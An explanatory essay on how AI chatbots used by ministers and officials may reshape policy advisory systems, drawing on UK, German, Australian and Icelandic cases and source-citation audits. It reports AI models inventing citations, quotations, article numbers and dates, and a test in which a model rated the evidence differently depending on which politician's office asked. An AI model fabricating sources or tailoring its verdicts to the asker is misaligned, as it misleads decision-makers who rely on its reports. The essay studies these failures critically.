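# How reliance on AI advisers could reshape whose advice governments hear

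## How advice reaches governments

A policy advisory system is the connected set of people and bodies that give a government information, analysis and recommendations. Its members include career officials, ministers' political aides, consultants, think tanks, academics, lobbyists, commissions of inquiry and international organisations. Ministers and officials now also ask AI systems to summarise evidence, list options or draft briefs. An AI adviser is a large language model (the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that someone uses to inform a decision, not just to edit text. Because AI advisers can come between decision-makers and other sources of advice, their spread may change whose advice governments hear. Political scientists have begun to treat this as part of their field. The first of the forty-four chapters in *The Routledge Handbook of Policy Advisory Systems* (Capano,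 Craft and Howlett, 2026) is about AI-generated advice.

Until fairly recently, scholars mostly studied one kind of adviser at a time, such as government analysts or lobbyists. In *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems*, Craft and Howlett (2013) objected that such studies miss how advisers affect one another. A think tank's report, for instance, may have no effect until a minister's aide picks it up. William Plowden's collection *Advising the Rulers* (1987) was an early attempt to look at advisers together, and in 1995 John Halligan, of the University of Canberra, developed the version of the idea that most later work builds on.

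Advice to governments is less orderly than the word "system" suggests. Craft and Halligan, in *Advising Governments in the Westminster Tradition*, interviewed people in and around government and found that some advisers work against each other. They also doubt that governments often think about the system as a whole. A minister hires a consultancy or closes a commission for short-term reasons, and the consequences for everyone else appear years later. Marciano and Craft (2023), in *Theorising policy advisory system management*, list "absent" as one of four forms of management, along with authoritative, dependent and laissez-faire.

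### Who advises, and who controls the advisers

Early models described advice as a market with three parties. Knowledge producers, in universities, statistical agencies and research institutes, supply data and findings. Decision-makers, such as cabinets, legislatures and senior officials with delegated powers, use them. Knowledge brokers select and repackage other people's research for decision-makers. A broker may be a researcher inside a ministry, a member of a temporary task force, or a specialist at a think tank or an interest group. Some versions left brokers out and described only two communities, producers and decision-makers. This was a serious omission, because research rarely arrives in a form a minister can act on. Brokers turn it into alternatives with reasons for each, and in doing so they decide what to leave out.

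In 2013, for example, the Welsh Government set up what is now the Wales Centre for Public Policy at Cardiff University to give ministers evidence from outside the civil service. According to Connell, Downe and colleagues (2023), in *Externalising policy advice within subnational governments*, the centre typically completes 15 to 20 projects a year for ministers. Its staff work out with ministers and officials what evidence they need, quickly review the existing research, bring in academics who know the field, and write a briefing or report.

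Halligan kept the classification of advisers by location and also classified them by how far the government controls them. Combining the two gives six categories. Halligan's categories appear below, slightly shortened, and most of the bodies named come from Craft and Halligan's *Looking back and thinking ahead* (2015).

| Where the adviser sits | High government control | Low government control |
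|---|---|---|
| The public service | Senior policy advisers in departments; central agencies such as Canada's Privy Council Office | Holders of statutory posts, such as New Zealand's commissioner for the public service |
| Elsewhere inside government | Political aides in ministers' offices; temporary policy units; parliaments of the British type | Permanent bodies with their own legal footing, such as Australia's Productivity Commission or the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility; the US Congress |
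| Outside government | Consultancies and charities on contract; community organisations subject to government | Trade unions, interest groups, independent community groups |

The House of Commons appears under high control because the governing party normally commands its majority, and Halligan observed that the work of parliamentary committees depended heavily on the executive's influence over what they looked into. The US Congress appears under low control because voters elect it separately from the president. Any placement in the table can change. Britain's select committees became considerably more influential between 2010 and 2015, after a change in their operating rules.

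Whether an adviser sits inside or outside government is a poor guide to its independence. A consultancy on contract is outside government but has a strong incentive to please its client. The Productivity Commission, which is part of government, can start its own inquiries, though most of its work comes from government referrals. Halligan also observed that advisers whom a government can direct are more likely to offer advice it already finds acceptable. He recorded the conventional wisdom that a minister needs a third opinion besides those of officials and political staff.

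### From one main channel to many

The older models assumed that insiders have more say over decisions because governments control them more easily. The Canadian political scientist Michael Prince contrasted that arrangement with a newer one using two ideal types, or deliberately simplified descriptions.

The older model takes its name from Aaron Wildavsky's 1979 book *Speaking Truth to Power*. A minister relies largely on the department's senior officials, who know the policy field and its history, stay anonymous, and give candid advice in a neutral manner. Policy work happens mostly within government, with an occasional advisory council or royal commission. In the newer model, ministers draw ideas from officials, aides, consultants, lobbyists, think tanks and the media. Senior officials are general managers who know more about process than about the subject. They are more visible to the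 public, and their advice is more guarded and compliant. "Neutral competence" gives way to "responsive competence". Prince sums up the newer approach as many actors sharing many truths in *Trends and directions in Canadian policy analysis and policy advice*.

It is unclear how far the older world ever existed. Sarantakis (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power*, an article for Canada's civil service training school, calls the idea one of the profession's most romantic notions. Connell and colleagues point out that Wales had no effective civil service monopoly on advice for outsiders to break. Before devolution in 1999, the Welsh Office mainly administered policy from England, and when an elected assembly took over, ministers relied on people they already knew in local government and the voluntary sector.

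Where the shift did happen, Craft and Howlett describe it as two trends. Externalisation is the growing influence of advisers outside government, and politicisation is the displacement of non-partisan official advice by partisan advice. The two can occur together, as when a minister prefers a friendly think tank to the department. They can also work against each other. Karthik Nachiappan's study, in the collection that Craft and Howlett introduce, found that Chinese governments turned to think tanks to offset advice from insiders they regarded as too political.

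Some explanations for why influence moved to advisers outside the civil service focus on demand. Elected politicians wanted more control over their departments, and outside advice weakened what they saw as a civil service monopoly. Globalisation and "wicked" problems, which resist any agreed solution, also made officials look less capable, so ministers sought advice elsewhere. Other explanations focus on supply. Either successive reforms reduced the public sector's capacity to give timely advice, or the number of outside firms and institutes grew until they formed a competitive market.

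Craft and Howlett list these as hypotheses and do not test them against each other, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more analysts might bring ministers back if departments had lost analytical skill, but would not if ministers had turned to outside advisers because they distrusted their officials. When Craft and Halligan reviewed the evidence for lost skill in 2015, repeated studies had found a decline in Canada's federal government. Many people believed there had been a decline in Australia too, but systematic evidence was lacking.

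Politicisation also works in more than one way. In their study of New Zealand, Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw distinguished between aides who keep officials' frank advice from reaching a minister and aides who colour the content of the advice. The minister might not notice either.

Craft and Halligan (2017) raise a larger objection in *Assessing 30 years of Westminster policy advisory system experience*. They compared Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, which share an administrative tradition, and concluded that the two trends mask patterns particular to each country. The pace, force and order of change all differed. Canada had 566 political aides in 2014 and Australia had 470 in 2007, while the UK had 114 in 2013 and New Zealand had 58 in 2007. Per head of population, New Zealand's figure is well above the UK's. Yet up to 2015 no New Zealand government had replaced the commissioner's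 choice of a department's chief executive with its own, so politicisation there had advanced through ministers' aides but hardly at all through chief executive appointments.

*Academic policy advice in consensus-seeking countries*, by Pattyn, Blum and colleagues, examines Belgium and Germany, where governments traditionally seek agreement with organised interests and expertise carries weight when representatives of institutions offer it. Advisers whom a British minister would call outsiders have long had a recognised place there. Many forecasts rest on Canadian or British experience and may not hold in these countries.

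### Closeness and influence

Working closely with a minister helps an adviser but doesn't guarantee influence. Craft and Howlett (2012), in *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence*, argue that influence depends more on the content of advice than on its source. A minister handling a scandal wants a press aide's assessment by the evening and has no use for even a good ten-year projection from a statistician, but would want that projection when redesigning pensions. The Australian scholar Scott Prasser calls these two kinds of advice "hot" and "cold" respectively.

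Jonathan Craft and Matt Wilder argue that the influence of advice depends on whether it has access to the people who decide in a policy field and whether it fits the ideas that already prevail among them. On this account, access does little for an adviser whose message none of those people is ready to accept.

Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy advised the federal government independently on sustainable development for 25 years. The government closed it in the 2012 budget, and senior ministers said openly that its advice conflicted with their aversion to a carbon tax. The environment minister added that the body dated from before the internet and that universities and other organisations now provided such research. The country's first Parliamentary Budget Officer took up the post in 2008, when it belonged to the Library of Parliament rather than a ministry. The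 officer's analyses often annoyed the government, and critics accused ministers of withholding basic information in return. But the post had a legal mandate, so ministers could not exclude it from the debate as easily as they had closed the Round Table.

An adviser has influence when the options considered, the evidence accepted or the decision taken would have been different without them. Advice that matches what a minister already believes is more likely to appear in the decision but less likely to have changed it. A consultant whose report endorses a settled plan has had no influence, unless the plan would have failed without the report. An official who removes one of four options before the minister sees the list may have had a great deal of influence.

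Nobody can observe what a government would have decided without an adviser, so researchers have to infer the adviser's influence from indirect evidence. Christensen (2022) reviews five methods in *Studying expert influence* and finds a weakness in each.

Process-tracing comes closest to establishing whether advice caused a decision. A researcher uses documents and interviews to trace what the experts wanted, what access they had, how they tried to persuade officials, and what the final policy was. This takes so much work that studies cover only a few cases. Surveys can cover more people. Brian Head and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Australian public servants how much importance they gave to different sources of knowledge. But respondents report impressions, and they may overstate the role of research because relying on it looks respectable.

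The remaining methods analyze documents. A researcher can score how closely a policy matches what experts recommended, although other people may have wanted the same thing. Software like that used to detect plagiarism can find passages that a government copied from an advisory report, but officials sometimes copy text in order to reject it, and advice given over the telephone leaves no text to find. Citations are easy to count, and Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt have counted them for more than 600 expert commissions, but a government may cite a report for show. Citations are perhaps more useful for following advice over time, since a report can matter mainly through the later advice that builds on it. *Unpacking the influence of policy advice using citation network analysis* uses them to trace how Norwegian advisory reports draw on earlier ones.

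Spending is not a reliable guide to influence either. Denis Saint-Martin, quoted by Craft and Halligan, warned in 1998 that there is no direct and simple causal link between higher spending on management consultants and greater influence.

Christensen simplifies his task by defining influence as an expert's ability to shape a policy decision in line with preferences that come from expert knowledge. He accepts that this leaves out consultancies for hire, whose independence is doubtful, and any shift in policymakers' thinking that never becomes policy. For an AI adviser, this definition would miss nearly everything of interest. A language model can change which options an official sees without having any policy preference of its own. If the official reads the model's list and then writes the brief unaided, the brief will contain no citation or copied sentence from the model.

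### What a large language model is

Craft and Halligan note that ministers were already searching Google and trading WhatsApp messages before chatbots arrived. A search engine returns a list of pages, whereas a chatbot composes an answer. Chatbots run on large language models, a form of generative AI, which *Better Policymaking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes as creating content from patterns in training data. The model produces text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragments are likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, and views and subjects that are common there tend to influence its answers more than rare ones. They then train it further on sample answers and ratings of its output, which strongly affects its tone, what it refuses to do and how readily it takes a side. The company or government department running the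 service can add hidden instructions (a "system prompt") to the user's question, such as to be brief or to prefer official sources. Many services also search the web or a store of documents and feed the passages they find into the model, so the answer depends partly on what the search ranked highly. The same question can bring different answers on different days because the model usually chooses among likely fragments with some randomness, and rephrasing the question can change the answer further. An official who asks how to reduce rough sleeping may get a list that runs from housing to addiction treatment, while asking which penalties reduce it narrows the list.

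## Where an AI adviser sits among the others

An official might use the same chatbot to tidy a letter and to ask which of two policies the evidence favours. Depending on the task, the chatbot is a tool, a knowledge broker or an adviser. To tell which, it helps to ask what the system selects for the user and whether the user would notice a different selection. A tool selects nothing that bears on the decision, a broker selects which parts of other people's work the user sees, and an adviser selects the options or recommends one.

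### From formatting a letter to weighing the evidence

Suppose an official asks a model to format a finished letter to a local council. She wrote the letter, so she can quickly check the result against her draft, and the formatting won't affect the government's decision. This is tool use, though similar tasks can also change the content. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed shortening speeches among the uses of Redbox, a chatbot that its AI team built for civil servants. A shortened speech may have lost a caveat, though the person who wrote it is well placed to notice.

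A model that summarises a submission, by contrast, acts as a broker, because people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original and will rarely notice what it leaves out. British officials already use AI this way on a large scale. Consult, another tool from the same team, sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, it sorted 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government credited the tool with speeding up its decision to replace the water regulator, Ofwat.

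Consult's sorting agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The 55% figure also shows that people often disagree about what a response means. In a later consultation on disability benefits, which the team summarises on its *Insights* page, reviewers kept Consult's suggested themes for 73% of responses and spent 19 seconds on each. The suggestions may have been good, or reviewers may have accepted them without much scrutiny.

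DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* said that the department would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. This process will pick up an argument that thousands of people make, but it may miss one made only by a single retired sewage engineer unless an official reads that response. Tired human analysts miss such arguments too, and policy teams that used Consult felt that it reduced bias. But when DSIT used the tool on a smaller exercise with 800 responses, officials still had to read every response to write the full report.

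A model that lists options is an adviser even if it recommends none of them, because a minister seldom chooses an option that nobody has put forward. In March 2025 DSIT released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state, had put to ChatGPT in his official role, along with the answers. Most were innocuous, such as which podcasts he should appear on and how to explain antimatter to a lay person. But he also asked why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. The answer, printed in full in DSIT's *Response* (2025), gave ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of government support. It also listed possible solutions that Kyle had not asked for, such as grants, training programmes and collaborations with technology companies.

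The list did not include leaving businesses to decide for themselves. The answer also lacked any comparison with other countries, which might have shown whether British firms were slow at all. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing Kyle's question on his blog, warned that AI research reports on such broad questions can mislead by omission, which is "very difficult to spot". None of this proves that ChatGPT influenced Kyle. He may have ignored the list, and a junior official might have written much the same one.

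Asking a model which position the evidence supports is the clearest case of seeking its advice, since ministers ask chief scientists and economists the same thing. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, from AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group in Germany and Switzerland, includes a small test of such a request. The researchers asked a model to help a policy analyst answer two emails about AI regulation before a parliamentary hearing. One came from the office of a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules, and the other from the office of the centre-right Friedrich Merz, which worried about the cost of compliance. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model rated the case for strong regulation as better supported in its first reply and the case for caution as better supported in its second, both times with medium confidence.

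The two emails came from different politicians and expressed different worries, so the test can't show which difference changed the verdict. The researchers also found cases where similar changes had no effect, and others where the model's answer pointed out the slant in the request. Even so, a minister who received either reply would have had a verdict on the evidence and no sign that a colleague might receive the opposite one.

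*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compares AI advisers with human aides using principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone delegates work to a person who knows more about it. A legislator can judge a human aide by past work and party ties, but can't inspect the data that went into a model, and a model has no career to lose if its advice turns out badly. These are good reasons to trust a model less than an aide, but they don't make its list of options less influential.

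AI also fits awkwardly into Halligan's table of advisers. Government staff built Redbox and decided who could use it, which would place it inside government and under high government control. But DSIT described the software as "the thinnest possible wrapper" around commercial models, so the substance of its answers came from outside companies. If a consultancy used one of those models to write a report, the minister would receive text from the same source through an adviser in a different part of the table.

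### What governments use now

DSIT developed the Redbox chatbot because civil servants had none they could use with sensitive documents, and the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. In February 2025 about 2,000 people at the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office were using it, and it processed 7,000 documents that month. By the summer it had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. In October its developers announced they were winding it down.

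The government kept using AI, but saw little point in maintaining a rival to Copilot, the chatbot Microsoft had made freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to have ChatGPT. The government's attitude to AI has if anything grown warmer since. On 1 October, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that Britain's AI minister had ordered changes to guidance urging civil servants to limit their use of AI.

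DSIT classed Redbox as a tool. Its official record stated that there was "no decision making process integration" and left users to check the answers, but it also listed "aiding in decision-making and policy development" among the benefits. The record described a risk the developers had noticed. Redbox could not search the internet, and they meant people to upload documents and work on those. Some users uploaded nothing and asked it questions as they would a search engine, which meant they were treating it as an adviser when the developers had built something close to a broker.

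The trade department still uses its own version of Redbox, although the central developers retired the original code in December 2025. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that their team had already changed the software a great deal by then. The department has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Apolitical's *DBT Assist*, but the product has kept its old initials. Users pick a specific task instead of starting from a blank chat window. One option is a checker for submissions, the papers on which British ministers base their decisions. A policy adviser praised the way it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases" and called it an independent pair of eyes. Senior officials have traditionally done this job, and a system that does it can change which evidence stays in a paper even if it writes none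 of the text.

Other governments have built AI systems too. Singapore's officials have Pair Chat for research and drafting, and Ideathon for generating ideas. The Swiss government has tested its own GovGPT, and Germany's federal and state administrations use several systems.

Ministers' own use of AI is harder to establish. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs and government modernisation, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used AI chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He said he gave the chatbot his unsorted ideas, asked it to organise them and add two or three more, thought about the result and tried again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch used freedom of information law to request the prompts he had written as a minister, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role.

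Both statements could be true if the ministry counts only official accounts or official documents. That would be a very narrow reading, since thinking about digital policy is a large part of a digital minister's job. Asking for two or three more ideas is also asking for options, so by the test above the chatbot was acting as his adviser. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister, Dorothee Bär. Merz, now chancellor, has said publicly that he tried an AI tool on his government's plan for an "active pension" and was astonished by its suggestions, which included specific wording. He did not name the tool.

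Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reported in August that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media. This rule would not obviously stop an official from reading a model's summary of the background and then writing the answer unaided. The model might still determine which facts the official thought worth including.

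### Use that nobody records

Official figures on licences and users leave out a good deal of how public servants use AI. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian state, territory and federal agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. Staff had learned to use free chatbots on their own devices and then used them at work, sometimes without clear permission and sometimes against the rules. Some used ChatGPT much like a web search, to find content and ideas. Others had more specialised products for analysing policy problems, or added AI-written code to economic models.

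The researchers recruited people who already knew about AI in policy work, partly through personal referrals, so the interviews can show which uses exist but not how common they are. Tangi and colleagues, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, go further and describe autonomous and often undocumented use in public administration as already widespread.

Freedom of information requests have not filled the gap. After Kyle's prompts came out, someone asked DSIT for four other ministers' prompts to ChatGPT and other generative AI systems. The department confirmed in its *Response* (2025) that it held the information, but refused to release it because separating out what it could disclose would be too great a burden. On the same day, in its *Response* (2025) to a request about ChatGPT alone, it stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. They may have used other systems, or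 the department's searches may have turned up many unrelated files, but outsiders cannot tell which. Redbox would have been little help to an investigator either, since it kept what users entered for only 30 days and even its administrators could not read it.

### The American tariff formula

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, with a different rate for many countries. Observers soon worked out how the administration had calculated them. For each country it took the US trade deficit in goods, divided it by the value of US imports from that country, and halved the result, with a minimum of 10%:

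tariff rate = ½ × (imports − exports) ÷ imports

In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and ran a deficit of about $295 billion. The deficit was 67% of imports, and half of that, rounded up, gives the 34% tariff that Trump announced. The formula that the US trade representative published looked more sophisticated because it had two extra terms, for how buyers respond to prices and how much tariffs raise prices. The office set these at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so have no effect.

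People then asked several chatbots how to solve trade deficits with tariffs and got much the same formula, along with warnings that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch suggests that officials took the formula from a chatbot and ignored the warnings, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

The match is weak evidence because it has other explanations. Anyone who believes tariffs should eliminate the deficit with each country, and who wants a number quickly, could come up with this calculation without help. The people who questioned the chatbots after the announcement already knew the answer and could word their questions to fit it. A chatbot with web search might also have found the formula in that week's news.

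A better test would take the models available in March 2025, without web access, and ask them a neutrally worded question many times. Researchers could put the same question to trade economists and to officials who had never seen the formula. If the models nearly always produced the formula and the people hardly ever did, coincidence would be a less plausible explanation. But the test couldn't show that anyone in the administration had asked a chatbot. For that, investigators would need dated chat logs and drafts in which the formula first appeared after a chatbot's answer.

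Even the logs might not settle the question, because an official could have thought of the formula first and asked a chatbot to check it. Establishing influence would also require evidence of what the administration would have done without the chatbot, such as an earlier draft with rates calculated by another method. And the influence might be limited to the rates, since Trump had wanted high tariffs for decades.

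### Several ways into the same decision

The tariff story involves a single question to a single chatbot. In ordinary policymaking, a model can affect one decision at several points.

*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from the British think tank the Institute for Government, points out that ministers can now ask an AI model about a new subject as well as commissioning advice from officials, which weakens officials' control over the information that reaches ministers. Better-informed ministers may ask better questions, but the institute worries that they will become attached to superficial talking points and that their private offices will find it harder to decide what ministers most need to read.

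Officials can use an AI adviser to draft. At a civil service event in 2024, the Redbox team showed its tool analysing a document on problems with the electricity grid and summarising ideas for improvement from a report by the energy regulator. The institute warns that the first draft of a submission may implicitly favour some political principles over others. An official who doesn't examine the draft closely could then pass on assumptions that the minister rejects. The institute thinks this is manageable, since checking a model's work resembles checking another official's. AlgorithmWatch is less confident, because checking depends on knowing which parts came from the model, and people further up the chain often won't know.

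Outside advisers can use a model before their work reaches government. McKinsey, a consultancy with many public-sector clients, has its own system, Lilli. Its director of product said Lilli saved consultants up to 30% of their time by helping them gather and synthesize information faster.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report that cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions for their benefits. Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the nonexistent works. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI tool under the department's licence, and agreed to repay the final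 instalment of its fee.

The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge objected that nobody could trust recommendations based on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. The department had accepted and published the report without catching the errors, and a specialist outside government found them. False references are among the easiest mistakes to expose, since a reader can look for the book. If the tool had instead left out a relevant option, Rudge would have had no false reference to check.

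British think tanks appear to be more cautious. For research published in May 2026, a survey went to 554 policy analysts at 94 UK think tanks, and eight analysts gave in-depth interviews. Generative AI played a fairly small role in their analysis. They used it for menial tasks and to help publicise their work, but still developed ideas and proposals themselves with only some support from it. This may be an underestimate, because think tanks sell their judgement, which gives analysts a reason to play down any help they get, and people do not always notice when a summary has shaped an idea. Use may also have grown since the survey. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that AI already writes most outside advice.

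Lobbyists can use the same chatbots as officials, and a ministry can't easily tell whether a lobbyist used one to write a briefing. A water company's lobbyist, a consultant, an official and the minister might all ask the same model how to reduce leaks. If it suggests the same remedy to all of them and the first three recommend it to the minister, the minister will seem to have four opinions in its favour, though all four may have come from the model.

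### How good the analysis is

An adviser's influence doesn't depend only on the quality of its advice, but poor work should eventually put people off. Early results were discouraging for AI. Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* compared briefing notes written by people, by a language model, and by a model with a person editing the output. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes against the same criteria. Only one panel knew that AI was involved, so that the researchers could see whether knowing this affected the judgements.

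The experts did not find the unedited machine-written notes useful, although their comments suggested that such notes could supplement an analyst's work. Safaei and Longo expected rapid improvement, especially if models could draw on earlier government briefings. Models have since become far more capable, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Lucau and Voicu tested newer models on actual legislation. In Romania, a proposed law comes with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six models the details of 15 proposals, without the memoranda, and asked each model to write the most likely explanation for each proposal. Each model did this five times, producing 450 texts in total. Another language model then scored how close each text was to the official memorandum, from 1 to 5.

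The three commercial models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored between 4.63 and 4.64 on average. Three models from Meta, which anyone can download, scored between 3.75 and 4.00. Anthropic's model scored higher for covering the right kinds of argument (4.45) than for getting particular facts right (4.09). Its texts had the structure and vocabulary of an official memorandum but included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a competence trap, because a fluent, well-organised document gives a busy legislative aide less reason to check the details.

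Performance also depended on the type of law. Proposals that put European Union directives into national law, or amended procedures, were easiest, with an average of 4.53 across all the models. Proposals with a local political motive were harder. The models averaged 3.93 on one that set aside money for a particular religious institution, and they gave plausible reasons for it that had little to do with the real ones. This fits the Institute for Government's argument that officials will increasingly be valued for unwritten knowledge, such as who wants a policy and why.

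These scores need careful reading because the judge was itself a language model, never gave less than 3, and tended to give longer texts higher marks. With only 15 proposals, one unusual law could noticeably shift the averages. A bigger problem is that the official memorandum served as the right answer. Governments write such documents to justify what they have already decided, so a high score means a model could anticipate the government's case. A legislator judging whether the law was a good idea would have needed other information, perhaps including the objections the memorandum left out.

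## Whose work and arguments an AI adviser passes on

The objections that a government leaves out of its memorandum may still exist, perhaps in a trade union's letter, a journal article or a nurse's complaint to her manager. A minister who consults an AI adviser will hear one of them only if somebody wrote it down where a developer could collect it for training, or where a search can find it when the minister asks. The model must then give it enough weight to include it in a short answer.

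### What developers could collect

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, so a model is more likely to repeat something that many websites have published, in a major language, without a paywall. A free report from a ministry or an international organisation is therefore more likely to be repeated than a paywalled journal article. Models can still pick up paywalled research from abstracts, which are usually free, and from news coverage, but they may then learn the headline result without its conditions.

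An AI adviser is less likely to pass on front-line knowledge. A benefits adviser may have noticed that one question on a form confuses nearly everyone over seventy, but if she has only told colleagues, AI developers cannot collect that insight. Urban (2025), in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*, observes that models tend to give "standard" answers and can struggle with very specific or very recent insights. He suggests sending junior officials to work in public services for a while so they can add the knowledge that models lack.

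Even when someone transcribes spoken evidence, a model may misread it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that systems trained mostly on English are geared to the structure of parliamentary debate or journalism, and can misclassify oral testimony and sermons. They can also treat different political ideas as equivalent. Fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal found that *demokaraasi* has more to do with collective security and solidarity than with choosing between candidates. A model that translated the word as "democracy" would mislead a minister about what people had asked for. Zaghouani gives examples but no test, so it is unclear how often current models make this mistake.

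In languages with little text online, any steady publisher supplies a large part of what a model can learn. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur data in the web data that developers train on.

Developers can counteract this, but only by making editorial decisions. The team that built TildeOpen, a model meant to treat European languages more equally, removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, including websites under EU sanctions, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. The team believed nobody had done this before in training a language model (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). An official who uses a model is affected by such decisions, or by the lack of them, usually without knowing.

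### What a search finds

Many chatbots search the web before answering, which lets them draw on recent documents and on sources too small to appear much in the training data. But publishers can refuse access. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, cites a study by a public relations firm in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. State broadcasters that want the widest possible audience have no reason to block them.

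The sources that AI tools cite can look odd to anyone who knows the country. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put news questions to four AI tools. The BBC did not appear in any answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, according to IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*. The BBC blocked the tools' software, but that doesn't fully explain its absence, because Perplexity was also blocked and still cited it widely. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that, on average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand. IPPR also found that AI companies pay some outlets and give them priority, while using other outlets' work for free.

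News questions are quite different from policy advice. The closest audit to policy comes from Iceland, which was preparing for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The University of Iceland runs a public information service on the EU, with state funding but editorial independence. Before relaunching it with AI, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026) tested two ways of answering the same 287 questions, some of which called for policy reasoning or comparisons with countries such as Norway. Google's Gemini answered once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the open web.

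Five experts then marked the answers and, separately, flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the old articles much less often, and only for being out of date, but the archive did not cover many of the questions, and the model declined to answer those. The fluency of a web-search answer and how well it fitted the question did not indicate whether its sources were sound.

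Gemini never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of the 287 web-search answers. It was already instructed to prefer reputable sources and given a list of trusted websites. In a separate test, the list raised the share of citations to those websites only from 12% to 21%. Many governments try to manage their chatbots with instructions like these, and the result suggests that they shouldn't expect much from them. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, so results in English might be better. But another 2026 study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that chatbots cited fewer sources and were less accurate in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the number of speakers can't be the only factor.

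*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used the Gini index to measure how unevenly four AI search engines spread their citations. The index is 0 if every cited website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if nearly all go to one. The four together scored 0.68, as they would if, for instance, a fifth of the websites split 88% of the citations equally and the rest split the other 12% equally. ChatGPT cited more sources per answer than its rivals on several topics but still had the highest concentration of the four, at 0.648, while Microsoft's Copilot had the lowest, at 0.492. A long list of references therefore doesn't show that a model has drawn on a wide range of websites.

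FDD's own audit shows how much such results depend on who classifies the sources. In late 2025, its researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to three chatbots and found what they called state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses. Wikipedia was the most cited source. Their list of propaganda outlets excluded the BBC but included Al Jazeera, which belongs to a foundation funded mainly by Qatar. Al Jazeera alone appeared in 52% of cases, so the 57% figure depends heavily on classifying it as propaganda, which many people would dispute. The finding that free outlets with large archives crowd out paywalled newspapers doesn't depend on that classification.

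Several audits have suggested a political lean in the sources that AI models cite. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested GPT models with web search on claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked. The models mostly cited fact-checkers, news outlets and government sites, which scored high for reliability and tended to lean left. The choice of claims partly explains this, because between 44% and 59% of responses linked directly to PolitiFact's own article.

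None of these audits used questions that officials had asked. Such questions are hard to obtain (the British government refused requests for them), so AlgorithmWatch used official guidance to guess at realistic prompts. A ministry's own system, which searches ministry documents, might give an official who asks about rail franchising a quite different mix of sources from any reported here.

### When the name changes the score

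Once a search has found a document or an official has pasted it in, the model may still treat it differently depending on whose name is attached. AlgorithmWatch gave a model a short argument that climate policy should reconsider nuclear power and asked it for a rating from 0 (completely invalid) to 1 (compelling and well-evidenced). The same text scored 0.78 when credited to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, part of the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model wrote that the foundation's name "severely undermines the argument's credibility" because it was highly implausible that the foundation would take such a position.

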